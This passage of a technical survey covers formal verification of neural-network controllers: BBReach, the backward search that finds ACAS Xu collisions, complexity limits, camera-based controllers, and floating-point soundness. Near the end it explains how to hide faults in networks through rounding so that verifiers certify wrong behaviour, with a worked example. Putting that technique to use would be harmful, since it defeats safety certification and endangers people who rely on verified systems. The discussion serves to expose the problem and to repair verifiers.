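They work through a plant with two variables, whose rates of change are x₂ − x₁³ for x₁ and u for x₂. The current box runs from 0.15 to 0.25 in x₁ and from 0.15 to 0.3 in x₂, so the cell borders cut it into four. One piece is [0.15, 0.2] × [0.2, 0.3]. If the network returns 0.5 there, a Taylor model of the plant shows that after 0.1 seconds the state lies in

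[0.172, 0.232] × [0.25, 0.35].

The new box crosses a border in each direction, so the next step has to cut it into four again. If every piece were split this way, there would be more than a million pieces after ten steps.

BBReach limits the number of boxes by merging two if they overlap or nearly touch along one axis and their ends almost agree along the others. It replaces them with the smallest box that contains both. In one of the paper's examples, [0.08, 0.16] × [0.3, 0.4] and [0.17, 0.25] × [0.32, 0.42] become [0.08, 0.25] × [0.3, 0.42], which has 28% more area than the two together. A long chain of neighbouring boxes also becomes a single box, which could add a lot of area if the chain rises in steps. In the tests, however, merging kept the number of boxes small and steady, and the sets stayed tight.

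The soundness proof is the usual induction over time steps. If the computed set contains the real state, so does one of its pieces, and the rounding layer guarantees that the network takes the queried action in that piece. The enclosure of the plant's motion therefore contains the real state up to and including the next reading. Merging can only add states, so the next computed set also contains the real state.

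Each cell includes its lower end but not its upper end, so a query exactly on the upper border would return the neighbouring cell's action. Querying the middle of a piece is safer. If a box ends exactly on a border, its last point belongs to the next cell and needs its own query.

BBReach is not complete, because merging and the enclosure of the plant both add extra states.

### BBReach against white-box tools

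Tian and colleagues tested BBReach on seven tasks with two to six state variables. For each task they trained two tanh and two ReLU networks of different sizes, for a total of 28 cases. Every network had to bring the system to a goal without letting it enter an unsafe region. BBReach verified all 28 cases, POLAR 24, ReachNN* 13 and Verisig 2.0 11.

Verisig's number is low mostly because it can't analyse ReLU networks, which account for 14 of its 17 failures. It verified 11 of the 14 tanh networks. POLAR's four failures were all on the larger network of a pair, where its calculation stopped before the system reached the goal.

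The table shows times in seconds on one processor core for some of the tanh networks. B1 and B5 are small benchmark plants, and "3 × 100" means three hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

| Task | State variables | Network | BBReach | POLAR | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 45.7 | 17 | 45 |
| B1 | 2 | 3 × 100 | 42.8 | 125 | 413 |
| B5 | 3 | 3 × 100 | 13.3 | 38 | 157 |
| B5 | 3 | 4 × 200 | 8.2 | 157 | 1,443 |
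| TORA | 4 | 3 × 20 | 133.2 | 45 | 69 |
| TORA | 4 | 4 × 100 | 112.3 | not finished | not finished |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 | 15.4 | 84 | 113 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 4 × 100 | 15.2 | 677 | 2,617 |

BBReach took about the same time on small and large networks, while the white-box tools slowed down a lot. It spends most of its time enclosing the plant's motion, so the slightly slower queries to a larger network hardly affect the total. Cell width affects it much more. BBReach took about three times as long on B1, which has two state variables and cells 0.02 wide, as on cruise control, which has six variables and coarser cells. POLAR was often faster on small networks. With the same number of cores, it beat BBReach in seven of the 24 cases that POLAR solved.

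The paper reports that BBReach was up to 182 times as fast as POLAR, but BBReach ran on 20 cores and POLAR on one. With one core each, BBReach was at most 44.5 times as fast. BBReach was also up to 176 times as fast as Verisig 2.0 when both used the same number of cores.

The tools also analysed different networks. BBReach's had the rounding layer, while POLAR's and Verisig's were ordinary networks trained for the same tasks. Tian and colleagues tried to make this fair by using the same architectures and training all the networks until they reached the best reward. They also started training from small weights, because Verisig's bounds become very loose with large ones. But the experiment still compares two ways of obtaining a verified controller. It doesn't show how the tools would perform on a network that someone has already trained.

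The rounding seems to have done little harm to the controllers. Over five training runs per task, networks with and without the layer earned similar rewards, and the layer added at most eight seconds to the training time.

The starting sets were small, however. In five of the seven tasks, they were no wider than one cell in any direction, so BBReach needed only a few queries for its first step. In the cruise-control task, the front car starts within a range of one metre, compared with 20 metres in the 2026 competition. The tests therefore give little evidence of how BBReach would perform on starting sets that span many cells.

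### Searching backwards from a collision

The enumeration by Jia and Rinard checks single pieces of advice from ACAS Xu-style networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, investigated whether the aircraft avoid collisions. They analysed the 45 public networks over the full range of training speeds. The ownship, the aircraft carrying the system, flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at up to 1,200. The system starts giving advice when the aircraft are 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. A collision means they are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

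The analysis assumes that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows all advice exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour the system. If the networks fail under them, the cause is not pilot delay or sensor noise.

These assumptions also make the plant linear. While the ownship turns at a constant rate c, its velocity components change according to

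vₓ′ = −c·v_y and v_y′ = c·vₓ.

The rates of change of the positions are the velocities, so the dynamics are linear, and multiplying the state by a fixed matrix gives the state one second earlier. Bak and Tran store sets in a flat-sided form equivalent to star sets. The multiplication transforms these sets exactly, so there is no wrapping effect.

Bak and Tran round the physical state rather than the network's inputs. The inputs include a distance and a bearing, so rounding them would produce cells with curved sides in the plane. Rounding the relative position gives square cells, whose intersections with the flat-sided sets can be computed exactly. The speeds and heading still define a slightly curved region of velocities, which they enclose in a flat-sided shape. At their cell size, this enlarges the region by only about 0.1 feet per second.

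The starting states surround the ownship at a distance of ten nautical miles, whereas the collision states fill a circle of radius 500 feet. Bak and Tran therefore search backwards from the collisions:

1. Turn the map so that the intruder is at the origin, flying east, and divide the collision states into small pieces. Each piece has its own ranges of position, heading and speeds, the latest advice, and a note of whether the aircraft are also closing vertically.
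2. Compute every state that could have led to the piece one second earlier under that advice.
3. Query the network once for each cell that these states touch, and keep the cells where it gives that advice. The advice from one step earlier determines which network runs, so the search tries all five possibilities.
4. Repeat from the cells that are left. If one of them lies entirely beyond ten nautical miles, there is a path from a starting state to a collision. If none are left, the piece is safe.

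When the search finds such a path, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft don't collide in the replay, they halve one of the cell widths and search again.

In the small loop with four cells, suppose states above 0.6 are unsafe after one step. The original network's action in the cell [0.5, 1] is −0.75, so the quantised loop takes x to x − 0.375, which is unsafe when x > 0.975. Replaying the midpoint of this unsafe range, 0.9875, in the unrounded loop gives about 0.494, which is safe. With eight cells, the quantised loop stays within ±0.5625, so the search ends with a proof.

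With the bump and four cells, every state in [0.5, 1] leads above 0.6. Replaying the midpoint, 0.75, leads to 0.875, so the original loop is unsafe. If we had started with eight cells, the queries at 0.625 and 0.875 would both have missed the bump. The search would then have ended with a correct proof that the quantised loop is safe, without revealing that the original loop is unsafe.

### The two theorems

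Bak and Tran prove a soundness theorem: if the search finds every piece of the collision set safe, the quantised system is safe. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a real path led from a starting state to a collision in the quantised system. Its last state would lie in one of the pieces, and the state before that would lie in the computed set of predecessors. The query for that earlier state's cell would return the advice the system gave on the path, so the search would keep the cell. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so the search would have followed the path back to its start and reported it.

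Their completeness theorem is that if refinement keeps shrinking the cells, the search eventually either proves the quantised system safe or finds a collision in the original. Suppose the original system has a small ball of starting states that all receive the same sequence of advice and all end in a collision. Each step is an invertible linear map, so the ball's image in the collision set has nonzero volume. Once the pieces are small enough, one of them fits inside that image, and tracing it back leads to the ball. The replay then produces a real collision.

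If collisions happen only from isolated states, the proof relies on computers being able to represent only finitely many numbers. Shrinking the cells everywhere to the spacing between those numbers would be infeasible in practice.

This is weaker than the usual completeness, because a proof for the quantised system ends the search without showing whether the original system is safe. The small loop with eight cells and a bump is an example.

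### Collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Bak and Tran started with cells 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. This divided the collision states into

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 pieces,

where the factors count positions, ownship speeds, intruder speeds, headings, previous advice and the two vertical cases. The search usually took less than a minute to find a path to a collision. When they replayed the paths on the original networks, the aircraft collided there too.

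In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The network advises a turn at the first reading after the intruder comes into range, but 56 seconds later the aircraft are only 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that the system may need a longer range, which would probably mean retraining the networks.

Another encounter is more worrying because the system causes the collision. A fast intruder approaches from behind, but the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. The network then advises right turns for almost a minute, which bring the ownship back in front of the intruder. A system can reduce the total number of collisions in simulation and still cause collisions in particular encounters.

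A third collision takes more than two and a half minutes to develop and involves a much slower intruder, at 390 feet per second. Shortly before the end, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, where its bearing value jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran think this jump in the input is the likely cause.

Most of the failures found involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so the next proof attempt covered only ownships flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. It also halved the cell widths for position and speed. With these changes, the search proved the quantised system safe after checking 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes. The speed restriction is severe, since 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner cruises.

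The limit is also close to where failures begin. With ownships at 950 to 1,000 feet per second, refinement led to a real collision at 964 feet per second. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same altitude, just under the 500-foot threshold for a collision.

The proof for fast ownships checks for collisions only once per second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each at 1,200 feet per second, their relative position changes by 2,400 feet between checks, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle without being inside it at any check. The search covers starting states at every distance, so a slightly earlier or later start would often put a similar encounter inside the circle at a check. But the network could give different advice in that encounter, so this doesn't prove that no collisions occur between checks. Bak and Tran say standard methods for enlarging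 the sets could extend the analysis to continuous time. The collisions they found are unaffected, because each occurs at a check.

### Comparison with tables and simulation

Bak and Tran also compared their backward search with Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of HorizontalCAS, which fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. That analysis took 227 CPU-hours, mostly to find the possible advice in 74 million cells. With the same speeds and the larger ACAS Xu networks, the backward search proved the quantised system safe in 60.6 seconds.

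The saving in computing work is at least a hundredfold. The ratio of the two times is more than 13,000, but the 60.6 seconds were on a server with 128 virtual processors, which amounts to at most about 2.2 CPU-hours. Part of the saving comes from an easier problem. HorizontalCAS allows a range of turn rates for each piece of advice and an intruder that turns by up to one degree per second, while Bak and Tran assume exact turns and an intruder that flies straight. The older analysis also covered unrounded networks. However, Bak and Tran's networks were larger.

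For a comparison with random testing, Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters on the original networks for each vertical case. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. When they were also closing vertically, all 150 million encounters produced only about seven collisions.

The simulated collisions were also less varied than those from the backward search. The table gives the most extreme speeds at which each method found a collision, in feet per second.

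| | Simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 927.6 | 390.1 |
| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Fastest ownship, closing vertically | 343.0 | 964.1 |

An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that an ownship flying faster than about 450 feet per second was safe. A probabilistic guarantee of the kind discussed earlier would have been valid, but even one that put the chance of a collision below 0.01% would not have ruled out any of these failures. The backward search starts from the collisions, so it finds these failures however rarely random encounters lead to them.

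### From the rounded controller to the original

Like enumeration, these proofs cover only the network with its rounding step, as Bak and Tran acknowledge. BBReach's networks already contain this step, but for ACAS Xu the developer would have to add the exact rounding the proof assumes. Bak and Tran rotate the map so that the intruder flies east, round the relative position, and then compute the distance and angles for the network. A system that rounded the distance and angles directly, as Jia and Rinard propose, would have different cells and need a separate proof.

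The rounded controller also has to perform well enough. Bak and Tran expect the loss in performance to be small in most cases, but they don't measure it for ACAS Xu. In the small loop with four cells, rounding kept the state from reaching its goal.

If the developer deploys the original network, the analyst has to account for how its actions vary within a cell. For a controller with numerical actions, a certified Lipschitz constant L is enough. If every state is within r of the centre of its cell, the analyst can add an unknown disturbance of up to Lr to the queried action. In the small loop with four cells and L = 1, this disturbance is at most 0.25, and the next set grows from ±0.625 to ±0.75. With ten cells, the next set is ±0.6, which proves the earlier specification for the unrounded loop.

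ACAS Xu's advice, such as "strong left", doesn't change gradually, so a small disturbance can't account for the difference between the quantised controller and the original network. The analyst would have to use a white-box verifier instead, as Julian and Kochenderfer do. Bak and Tran's search discards a cell if the network doesn't give the required advice at the one queried state, but the original network might give that advice elsewhere in the cell. A search that discarded a cell only when the verifier ruled out the required advice throughout it would be sound for the original network at the moments the search checks. But it might follow paths that no real encounter takes, so it could fail to prove a safe system safe.

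The verifier would also have to bound the conversion from positions to distances and angles, which Clavière and colleagues already do with interval arithmetic. The extra work might be manageable if most cells allow only one piece of advice, as in the car's table, but nobody has reported what share of Bak and Tran's much coarser cells do.

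## What limits each method: dimension, network size, time horizon and arithmetic

Most closed-loop proofs so far cover systems with a few state variables, networks of at most about a thousand neurons, and short runs. Faster computers can extend these limits, but some obstacles are mathematical and affect every method of a given kind.

### Why exact analysis of a network is hard

The basic white-box question about a ReLU network is whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given range. This problem is NP-complete, so a correct "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds the answer quickly in every case. The 2017 Reluplex paper stated this result, but its proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired.

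The certificate lists the state of every ReLU, on or off. With those states fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can quickly find a suitable input or show that none exists for those states. Finding the right states is difficult because N neurons allow 2ᴺ combinations.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in its class, Sälzer and Lange translate a standard NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. The network has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables, and it computes

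y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − tⱼ).

For each clause j, tⱼ is the sum of three terms, x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. The first sum measures how far the inputs are from ½, so it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. At such inputs, the second sum subtracts 1 for each false clause. For instance, "A or B or not C" contributes −ReLU(c − a − b), which is −1 only when C is true and A and B are false. So the output can reach n/2 exactly when the clauses have a solution, and a fast algorithm that always answered the question about the network could also be used to solve 3SAT quickly.

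This network has one hidden layer and one output, so the problem is already hard for shallow networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a single output stays below a threshold is also hard for such networks. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that the hard cases don't depend on perfectly tuned weights.

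But the translation needs one input per variable, and a controller usually has few inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along one flat boundary, so with two inputs, 100 neurons divide the input space into at most 5,051 pieces. The limit rises to about 79 million with five inputs and about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ with 12, which is still far below 2¹⁰⁰. An analyst can solve one small linear problem on each piece.

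For h hidden layers of n neurons and d inputs, the number of pieces grows at most like n^(hd). In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming the widely believed conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time. They also show that the verification problem is NP-hard even for one input if the number of layers can grow.

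Lipschitz methods face the same obstacle. For networks with two hidden layers, even approximating the Lipschitz constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

### Why no program can settle every closed loop

Reachability is even harder to analyze for the closed loop than for the network alone. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every loop with a ReLU controller, whether it ever reaches a given set of states. They prove this by showing that such loops can simulate a computer.

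The computer is a two-counter machine, a program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops the program. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no program can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever stops.

The plant's state consists of the current line number p and the two counters, c₀ and c₁. The network reads these three numbers and outputs their values after the next instruction, and the plant simply copies the output into its new state. To recognise line 7, for example, the network can use the triangular bump from the small loop:

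a = ReLU(p − 6) − 2 ReLU(p − 7) + ReLU(p − 8).

This is 1 when p = 7 and 0 at every other whole number. If line 7 adds one to the first counter, the new value is c₀ + a, and if it subtracts one, the new value is ReLU(c₀ − a). For a jump, the network also needs ReLU(1 − c₀), which is 1 only when the counter is zero. If a state is unsafe when p is the number of the stop line, the loop reaches an unsafe state exactly when the machine stops. A verifier that could determine whether every such loop is safe could therefore determine which machines stop, which no algorithm can do.

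The network in this proof has three inputs and six hidden layers, and the loop starts from a single state. A simpler controller doesn't help, since Schilling and other co-authors had already built such a machine with a decision tree that only compares single variables with constants. Querying every leaf of that tree would reveal all its actions, but not whether the loop ever becomes unsafe.

The proof needs an unlimited time horizon. Over a fixed number of steps, this loop is a single deep ReLU network, and the question is no harder than the open-loop one. For a class of plants that includes those switching between linear modes, Schilling and Zimmermann also show that a program that checks one step after another will eventually find a failure if one exists, though it never finishes if none does.

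Some systems can still be proved safe for all future time. If a computed set contains all its own successors and no unsafe state, a system that starts in the set stays safe forever. However, no method finds such a set for every safe system.

### Counting queries and cells

We can calculate exactly how many queries are needed in a simple case. Take a function of n variables, each between 0 and 1, whose output changes by at most L times the largest change in any variable. Suppose the function is zero everywhere, and an analyst who knows only L wants to prove that its output stays below e.

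Divide the region into cubes with sides just under 2e/L and query the centre of each. Every point in a cube is less than e/L from the centre in each variable, so the function stays below e. This takes about

(L/2e)ⁿ queries.

Choosing the queries more cleverly cannot reduce this number. A spike of height e with the steepest permitted slope fits inside a cube with sides 2e/L. If one of these cubes contains no query, the function could have a spike there and still return zero at every query. Searches like DeepNNC's save queries when some regions are clearly far from the limit, but here every region looks the same.

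A decision table grows in the same way. If each cell's action may differ from the original network's by at most e, the cells need sides of about 2e/L, so the decision table has (L/2e)ⁿ cells. The table below gives the counts when L/2e is 10, which means ten cells per axis. It also gives the time to query every cell at about 2.2 million queries per second, the speed Jia and Rinard reached with their small network on one processor core.

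| State variables | Ten cells per axis | Time | Twenty cells per axis | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.04 seconds | 3.2 million | 1.4 seconds |
| 7 | 10 million | 4.5 seconds | 1.28 billion | 9.5 minutes |
| 12 | 1 million million | 5 days | 4,096 million million | 58 years |

A five-day computation is feasible, but ten cells per axis is coarse, and halving the cell width in 12 dimensions multiplies the work by 4,096. A closed-loop proof also has to track the plant's motion from each cell. Bak and Tran's backward search handled about 1,900 pieces per second on a large server, and at that rate a trillion pieces would take 16 years.

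These counts are for a full table, but an analysis that starts from a small set can skip the cells the system never enters. Jia and Rinard also suggest rounding strongly correlated inputs together, which leaves out combinations that don't occur. White-box methods can reduce the work further by treating a whole set of states as one piece. CORA proved the 12-variable quadrotor safe in about half a minute, faster than any grid over 12 variables could.

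### Controllers that see through a camera

A controller that takes images has too many possible inputs for a full table. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) studies an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a wing camera. Each image has 200 × 360 pixels with three colour values each, or 216,000 numbers. Earlier researchers shrank the images to 8 × 16 grey pixels to make verification possible. Even if each of those 128 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible images, and with 256 shades of grey there would be about 10³⁰⁸.

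White-box methods are also hard to apply here, because nobody can specify all the images a real camera might produce. The usual solution is the image generator described earlier, which Katz and colleagues used for this aircraft. Together, the generator and controller have only four inputs: the sideways position, the heading and two numbers that represent variations in the scene.

Katz and colleagues bounded the steering command separately from the state and rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduce the error from both steps by passing each set through the image generator, the controller and the plant together, for several time steps if needed, before rounding to cells. For the taxiing aircraft on a 128 × 128 grid, the earlier method's sets shrank until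 they settled at 661 cells. Analysing the parts together reduced this to 383 cells, and taking two time steps at once reduced it to 240. Each settled set contains its own successors, so these results hold for all later time.

The second test was the first closed-loop reachability analysis of a controller with convolutional or transformer layers, which are used in modern image recognition. The controller has to brake a car before it hits a stopped vehicle. The state space, distance and speed, is divided into a grid of 10,000 cells, and the table shows how many were proved safe.

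| Steps analysed together | Convolutional, 20 readings per second | Transformer, 10 readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 390 |
| Two | 384 | 2,890 |
| Three | 2,669 | 5,707 |

Simulations found crashes from 3,463 cells with the convolutional controller and 3,517 with the transformer. Even with three steps, 3,868 cells remain undecided for the convolutional controller and 776 for the transformer. Cai and colleagues stopped at three steps because each extra step adds another copy of both networks, which slows the verifier.

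These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. In the braking test, each of the four numbers that vary the scene ranged only from −0.01 to 0.01, so the proofs probably cover little of what a real camera would see. They are stronger than simulations of the same model, but they don't show that the car is safe on a road.

### Larger networks

Running a network takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the computation per query is proportional to the number of parameters, as *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) notes. Jia and Rinard's large network had only 5.7 times as many parameters as their small one, so enumeration slowed down far less than the white-box tool ReluVal did.

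A white-box method has to account for what each neuron might do. If a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, enclosing the ReLU introduces an error, which the next layer's weights can magnify. This widens the input ranges computed for later neurons, so more of them could be either on or off. In a large enough network, the computed range for the action can cover everything the motor can do, in which case the analysis provides no information about the controller. Exact methods avoid these errors but have to consider more combinations of on and off neurons. Jia and Rinard's small network has 250 ReLUs, and their large one has 700.

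The number of neurons a verifier can handle depends on the property being checked. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, such as an image classifier's resistance to small changes. The set of inputs around one image is small, which probably keeps many neurons from switching between active and inactive. A closed-loop analysis has to cover a much wider set of states and repeat the calculation at every step, which may be why a thousand neurons is already a lot for a controller.

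Network size still has some effect on query methods that use a certified Lipschitz constant. The constant is harder to bound tightly for a larger network, and a looser bound can require more queries. With five variables, doubling the bound L multiplies the worst-case number of queries by 32.

### Longer runs and shorter steps

In a step-by-step analysis, suppose each step multiplies the width of the computed set by a and then adds an error e. After k steps, an initial width w has become

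aᵏw + e(aᵏ − 1)/(a − 1).

If a is less than 1, the errors never add up to more than e/(1 − a). In the small loop, a method that uses the relation u = −x has a = 0.5, so an error of 0.1 per step contributes at most 0.2 however long the run. A method that treats x and u as independent has a = 1.5, and the same error contributes about 11 after ten steps. A long horizon is therefore manageable if the loop is stable and the method's value of a reflects this.

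Shorter control steps can make the analysis worse even when they improve the controller. In the braking test, each cell is 0.6 metres long, and the slowest cars move at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Such a car covers at most 1.5 centimetres in a step of 0.05 seconds, but if any part of the computed set crosses into the next cell, the analysis adds that whole cell. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the set can reach the obstacle from 60 metres away, although the car has moved at most 1.5 metres. Cai and colleagues therefore could not prove any cell safe when they analysed one step at a time.

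They then gave the convolutional controller fewer readings. The share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% at 20 readings per second to 7.4% at ten and 3.5% at five. Slowing the controller made it easier to verify, but the car braked slightly worse, with 4.4% more unsafe cells in simulation at five readings per second than at 20.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead let the network act continuously. In each cell, they fit a linear formula to the network's action and use a verifier to bound the difference between the two. They give the formula to CORA, with the difference as an unknown disturbance, and CORA follows the motion in continuous time. The formula has to hold wherever the state goes during the analysis step, so if the state leaves the region they checked, they enlarge it and start again. They verified part of the taxiing problem this way, though some queries about the network were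 difficult for existing verifiers.

For methods that query whole trajectories, like DeepNNC, a long horizon is expensive because the Lipschitz constant can grow at every step. With a constant of L per step, the worst-case number of queries for k steps is

(Lᵏ/2e)ⁿ.

The earlier example had a constant of about 17,000 after 50 steps. Proving a margin of 0.1 with that constant would take about 85,000 queries for one starting variable and more than 7 billion for two.

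In a chaotic system the constant has to grow, because runs that start close together separate exponentially. In a stable loop it grows only because the bound is loose, and a proof that runs converge, like that of Wang and colleagues, can replace it with a fixed constant.

### When the deployed network rounds

Many verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed network usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation. These numbers hold 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, and (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ equals 0 instead of 1.

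Someone could hide a fault in the small loop this way:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + 1 − [(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴].

In real arithmetic, the last terms cancel, so u is −x, and a correct proof shows that the next state lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. A computer that evaluates the expression from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gets 0 for the bracket, so u is −x + 1 and the next state can be as large as 1.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presented the first systematic attack of this kind. Jia and Rinard darkened images until an exact verifier could only just prove that a small change wouldn't alter the classifier's output. Then they added tiny random changes within the permitted range. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the running network classified differently, although the verifier had ruled this out. The attack on these images didn't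 work against CROWN, because its bounds were too loose to prove any of the borderline cases. CROWN did give a wrong result on a network that Jia and Rinard designed for that purpose.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built sums like the one above into an image classifier. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one arithmetic precision and 0.11% at another. They tested ten verifier set-ups, including versions of β-CROWN (a component of α,β-CROWN), and none detected the hidden behaviour.

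Computers can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. One network was 98.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but 0.11% accurate when it handled them one at a time.

Ordinary networks seem much safer than these, which were built to deceive. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that does all its own calculations exactly. On three ordinary classifiers, he found false certificates only for input changes of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the sizes of change people normally use. He then added a million to every neuron in one network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now false. For two other networks, at least 2.5% and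 7.9% of certificates were false.

A developer who trained a controller can probably treat rounding as a small error, but someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier shouldn't. But even a small error can grow in a closed loop. In the 50-step example, an action error of one millionth at every step could move the final state by up to about 0.009.

### Repairs available by 2026

A verifier can prevent its own rounding errors from invalidating a proof by rounding every bound in the unfavourable direction. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes a tool that does this when it checks proofs that neighbouring runs converge. The tool may use ordinary floating-point arithmetic to reject a candidate proof, but it accepts one only with a safely rounded bound at every grid point. The accepted proof holds for the network as a function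 of real numbers. It does not cover rounding errors in the deployed network.

Murray accounts for that as well. A network that rounds has no useful Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost equal. He therefore keeps the constant of the real-number network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the region. If that bound is D, the action at a distance r from a query differs from the queried action by at most

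Lr + 2D.

The check takes milliseconds per input. Murray proved the theory in the proof checker Rocq. The theory covers ReLU and similar functions but excludes sigmoid and tanh, whose values must themselves be rounded. The certifier is a separate Python program and has no such proof.

A general software verifier could analyse the network's code directly, including the effects of rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 small problems with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer. Rounding can make even simple functions behave unexpectedly. For example, the activation function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows from 0 in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating point it gives 0.9375 at 15 and slightly less at an input about 0.000003 higher.

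The developer can also make the network easier to analyse. Szász and colleagues point out that interval bounds enclose the deployed output if the computer always adds in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the weights and the neurons' values each to multiples of a fixed step. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible computing error, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of that product removes the error.

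### Why enumeration avoids the problem only for the network

With a quantised controller, the analyst can query the deployed code, so the returned actions already include every rounding error. This works only if the queries run the same way as the controller will in service. Jia and Rinard evaluated the network in batches on a workstation for their timing test. Changing the batch size alone reversed the behaviour of one network built by Szász and colleagues. A certifying run should therefore use the flight computer or an exact simulation of it, with the same batch size and order of operations.

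The computer calculates the input-rounding step in floating point, so a state extremely close to a cell border could end up on either side. A closed-loop analysis should therefore allow both cells' actions there.

This shortcut does not work for the plant, because the analyst still has to enclose the plant's motion from every state in a cell and round every bound outwards. If the program uses ordinary floating point for this step, the closed-loop proof may be wrong even though every action in the table is correct.
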